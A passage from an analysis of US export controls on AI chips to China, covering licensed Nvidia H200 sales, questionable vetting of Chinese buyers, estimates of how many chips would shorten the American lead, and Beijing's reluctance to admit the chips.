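| 50% | 1.7 years | 2028 | 2031 |

The value of g is unknown, but the production figures give a rough idea of its size. If a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output exists only because of the controls, that share is equivalent to 220,000 H100s, or about 8% of the compute ChinaTalk thought China could use in April. If half of the output does, the figure is 16%. The 10% and 20% rows are therefore the most relevant for now, though this effect could grow as Chinese factories expand.

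If decisive AI arrives by 2028, as Dario Amodei's forecasts suggest, the controls are worth having in almost every row, even though they push China to make its own chips. If it arrives in the 2040s, they are not worth it unless that push is very weak or controls on chipmaking machines hold China's effort back for much longer. In his CSIS essay, Barath Harithas warns against celebrating early victories in a contest that may have only just begun, because nobody knows when decisive AI will arrive.

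A government also has to act without knowing when decisive AI will arrive. Suppose it will arrive at the end of either 2028 or 2041, a month of lead is worth the same on both dates, and g is 10%. The chip control lengthens the lead by 2.4 months on the early date and shortens it by 3.6 months on the late one, so it is worth having only if the early date is at least 59% likely. If controls on chipmaking machines delay the spur to China's own chipmaking until 2030, the early date needs to be only 39% likely.

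## Licensed sales of the H20 and H200

Since 2025 the Trump administration has responded to Huawei's growth by licensing sales of older Nvidia chips to China. It hopes that Chinese developers will keep using American hardware, leaving Huawei with fewer customers. The policy gives China more compute now in order to weaken its chip industry later.

### From the H20 to the H200

Selling China weaker chips was also President Biden's policy. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* quotes his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as saying that American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" such as the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025. It reversed that decision in July, after Jensen Huang lobbied at the White House, and in August it announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue.

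Allowing sales of the H200 was a much bigger concession, since its total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's and far above the 2023 limit. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% cut. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed banned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on 13 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to JD Supra, the ceiling for this review is a TPP of 21,000, just high enough to include AMD's rival MI325X.

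Licences require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and the buyer to screen its own customers. Exports to China may not exceed half of what the seller supplies to American customers, so Nvidia would have to sell 1.2 million H200s in the United States before it could send 600,000 to China.

Only exports from the United States qualify. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government collects its share when they enter. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of such chips unless they help to build up the American technology industry. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the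 chips as imports. Brookings reports that some commentators still regard the arrangement as an illegal sale of licences.

### What reached China

In January Quartz reported, citing Reuters, that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. By mid-May Washington had licensed about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but Nvidia had not shipped any H200s to them, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

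The delay was mostly in Beijing, where the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, has to approve every purchase. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that "very few" chips had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Chinese officials relaxed their restrictions a little that summer, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running models. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Their American licences reportedly allow up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those kept in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity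 to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

About that many were in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small, unknown quantities indirectly. The mainland therefore probably has tens of thousands of authorised chips.

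### Who passed the security review

Even these few sales have raised doubts about Washington's vetting. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Business Times, examines New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that passed the Commerce Department's review. Its listed address in a Beijing industrial park was empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the park's managers had no record of the company. Corporate records connect its owners to a private equity fund that Washington blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with that fund.

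The Times reported that the department approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers. Analysts suspect that the company is a front, but this has not been established. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) instead treats New Matrix as an approved buyer and discusses it under the heading of the grey market. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) adds that nobody faces charges and that there is no public evidence that any of New Matrix's chips reached a forbidden user.

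A vetting failure at an assembler is still risky, because an assembler handles servers meant for other companies and could send them to a customer BIS never reviewed. In September the Times reported that the office of another approved company, Maginfra, also appeared deserted. Analysts suspect that Maginfra is an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on a US trade blacklist. More than 20 Chinese companies have passed the review, and the US government has not published the full list. The Commerce Department says it weighs the security risk of each application and has hired over 90 enforcement staff this year.

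There are signs of pressure to approve licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pushed staff to speed them up. The government also has a financial incentive to approve sales, because it earns money from each one. Once a chip is in China, American officials can do little to track it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that buyers can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide the real users.

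### The case for selling

Kessler's official justification for controlled H200 sales, given in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, is that they will "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That ecosystem is mainly software. Each laboratory that switches from Nvidia's CUDA tools to Huawei's helps improve Huawei's tools, which makes it easier for the next laboratory to switch. H200 sales could slow this process by removing the reason to switch.

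Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, wanted controls to be "extremely selective", according to Mills. He argued that broad restrictions push other countries to develop their own technology and deprive American companies of revenue that pays for research. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time of the H200 decision, defended sales of older chips as a way to take business from Huawei.

Dependence could also give Washington leverage, since it could threaten to stop sales. But the threat affects only future deliveries, and chips already in China keep working for years. Washington also made supply look less reliable when it banned the H20 and allowed it again three months later. A Chinese company choosing between CUDA and Huawei's software now has to consider that Washington might ban sales again.

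Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. At the price used earlier for the smuggling cases, $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, servers containing the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost $22 billion to $38 billion, though server makers and the US government would take part of that. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, but that can't include all its sales, because IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

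The argument about research funding looks weak. China provided 9% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year ending January 2026, by Mills's figures, and McGuire's estimates show Nvidia's output of AI chips growing by half in 2026. A company growing that fast can pay for research without China. Huang's argument about rival technology depends on what Chinese buyers and officials do, not on Nvidia's finances.

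### Whether AI progress had levelled off

Brookings, which has no commercial interest in the sales, argues for allowing them. It says a chip blockade made sense if superintelligence was a few years away and required the most advanced chips, because a short delay for China could then give the United States a permanent advantage. By February 2026, Brookings no longer thought that scenario was likely. It thought that scaling had "hit a wall", that future gains would come from useful applications, and that leading models had become hard to tell apart. If so, strict controls would give up the top end of the world's largest chip market for little benefit.

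The premise was easier to believe in February than it is now. The best American models had hardly improved between August and November 2025, but the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining began the same month that Brookings published its article, and METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. By November 2026 the best model scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, 24 points above GPT-5 fifteen months earlier. That is about 19 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 14. Progress sped up partly because of pretraining, which Brookings had thought was becoming less promising. The gap between the best American models and Kimi K3 also grew after July, so leading models became easier to tell apart.

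The record of 2026 doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, so a supporter of sales could accept it and still expect many years of ordinary competition. But AI companies that spring were somewhere between imminent superintelligence and a plateau. Although Mythos Preview was not superintelligent, a few months' head start with it helped software makers fix security flaws, and advantages of that kind can be enough to justify controls.

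Brookings also cited GLM-5, a Chinese model that it said relied entirely on Chinese chips, as evidence that controls had limited effect. Claims about which chips a model used deserve caution, because accounts conflict over which ones DeepSeek used for V4.

### What an H200 is worth to a Chinese laboratory

Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, called the December decision "nuts" and said the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". The specifications support his concern. An H200 has about twice the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 950 and faster memory than either version of that chip.

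If Beijing let in all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, China would gain more computing power for training than Huawei's whole output for 2026 can provide. Those H200s have the same TPP as 600,000 H100s, while Epoch AI expects the chips suited to training that Huawei makes in 2026 to equal about 490,000 H100s.

The 600,000 H200s would add to China's compute unless their sale prevented Huawei from making chips with the combined computing power of 600,000 H100s, about two-thirds of its total output for 2026. That won't happen soon, since Huawei can sell almost everything it makes. The lost production could add up over several years if lower revenue led Huawei to build fewer factories, but the Chinese state can replace lost revenue with subsidies.

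H200 sales may also leave American laboratories with fewer chips. When the Chinese orders arrived, Nvidia asked TSMC about making more H200s, and any factory capacity or memory used for them can't be used for newer chips.

### How many H200s would double China's compute

At the growth rates in the first section, doubling China's compute shortens the American lead by 3.3 months. ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's compute for April 2026 was 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including 1.03 million rented abroad. Doubling that would take about 2.8 million H200s. If the November 2026 rule cut off all the rented chips, China would have 1.77 million H100 equivalents left, and doubling that would take about 1.77 million H200s.

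| H200s that reach Chinese laboratories | Lead lost if China keeps its rented chips | Lead lost if China has only its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (five companies with 10,000 each) | 0.1 months | 0.1 months |
| 200,000 (upper end of Beijing's reported approvals) | 0.3 months | 0.5 months |
| 600,000 (the stock in Hong Kong) | 0.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 1 million (ten companies with 100,000 each) | 1.5 months | 2.2 months |
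| 2 million (the orders reported in January) | 2.6 months | 3.7 months |
| 2.8 million | 3.3 months | 4.6 months |

The chips China has received so far have shortened the US lead by a few days. The January orders would have shortened it by about as much as a doubling, which is serious for a lead of less than a year.

These figures could be too high, because China has added chips since April and each H200 now adds less relative to the larger stock. They could also be too low, because TPP doesn't account for memory. The H200's memory is about 40% faster than the H100's, so about 2 million H200s would match 2.8 million H100s on tasks limited by memory speed, such as generating long answers.

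As with smuggled chips, one laboratory can gain much more than the national average. Press reports in early 2025 put DeepSeek's stock at 50,000 Nvidia chips. If it still has only those, and each is as good as an H100, a delivery of 50,000 H200s would double its compute and bring it 3.3 months closer to the leader, while the national lag would shrink by about three days.

The H200 licences also work against the November rule on rented chips. Losing all its rented chips would set China back 2.2 months, but only 0.8 months if it received the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong in their place. Washington would also have moved Chinese training out of data centres it can supervise.

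### What Beijing's reluctance shows

Keeping China dependent on American chips requires China to cooperate, and Beijing has done so very little. It wants H200s for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and Chinese chips for serving users. If that policy holds, Chinese laboratories will get help with their hardest problem while Huawei keeps most of its customers. Sacks saw this difficulty early, remarking that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

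Yet Beijing's refusal to let in H200s supports part of the argument for sales. Chinese officials seem to agree with Huang that American chips would hold back their own chipmakers, and they are blocking the chips for that reason. If H200s posed no threat to Huawei, Beijing would have less reason to keep them out while Chinese companies were short of chips. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking over 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier.

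Chinese companies still want American hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the controls, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders are good evidence for Huang's claim about demand, but they weaken the case for selling the H200 in particular, since the weaker cards also keep developers on Nvidia's software. The cards aren't harmless, though, because 3 million of them would equal about 450,000 H100s if each had the TPP of an H20.

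China's response is also a problem for Sullivan's side. He said China's leaders "can't believe their luck", but they left most of the chips in Hong Kong. A government that expected the AI race to be decided by 2028 would presumably have taken every H200 it could get. Perhaps Beijing doesn't expect the race to be decided that soon, or perhaps refusing did it little harm while its companies could rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. It may also be holding out for better chips in its trade talks with Washington. The reported motive, a reluctance to rely on American technology, is compatible with all three explanations.

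Some of Huawei's growth would probably have happened without the American bans. Since January 2026 Washington has been willing to license a chip better than anything Huawei makes, and Huawei has kept its customers because Beijing has shielded it from competition. Critics of the controls who say the bans gave Huawei its market can reply that China's distrust comes from the bans of 2022 and 2023, and that an offer to sell doesn't undo it.

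The rule on rented chips will show how much Beijing is willing to give up for self-reliance. Once Chinese laboratories lose their clusters abroad, Beijing may release the H200s held in Hong Kong, which would mean that its reluctance depended on having other sources of Nvidia chips. If it still keeps them out, no chip that Washington is likely to license will make China dependent on American chips.
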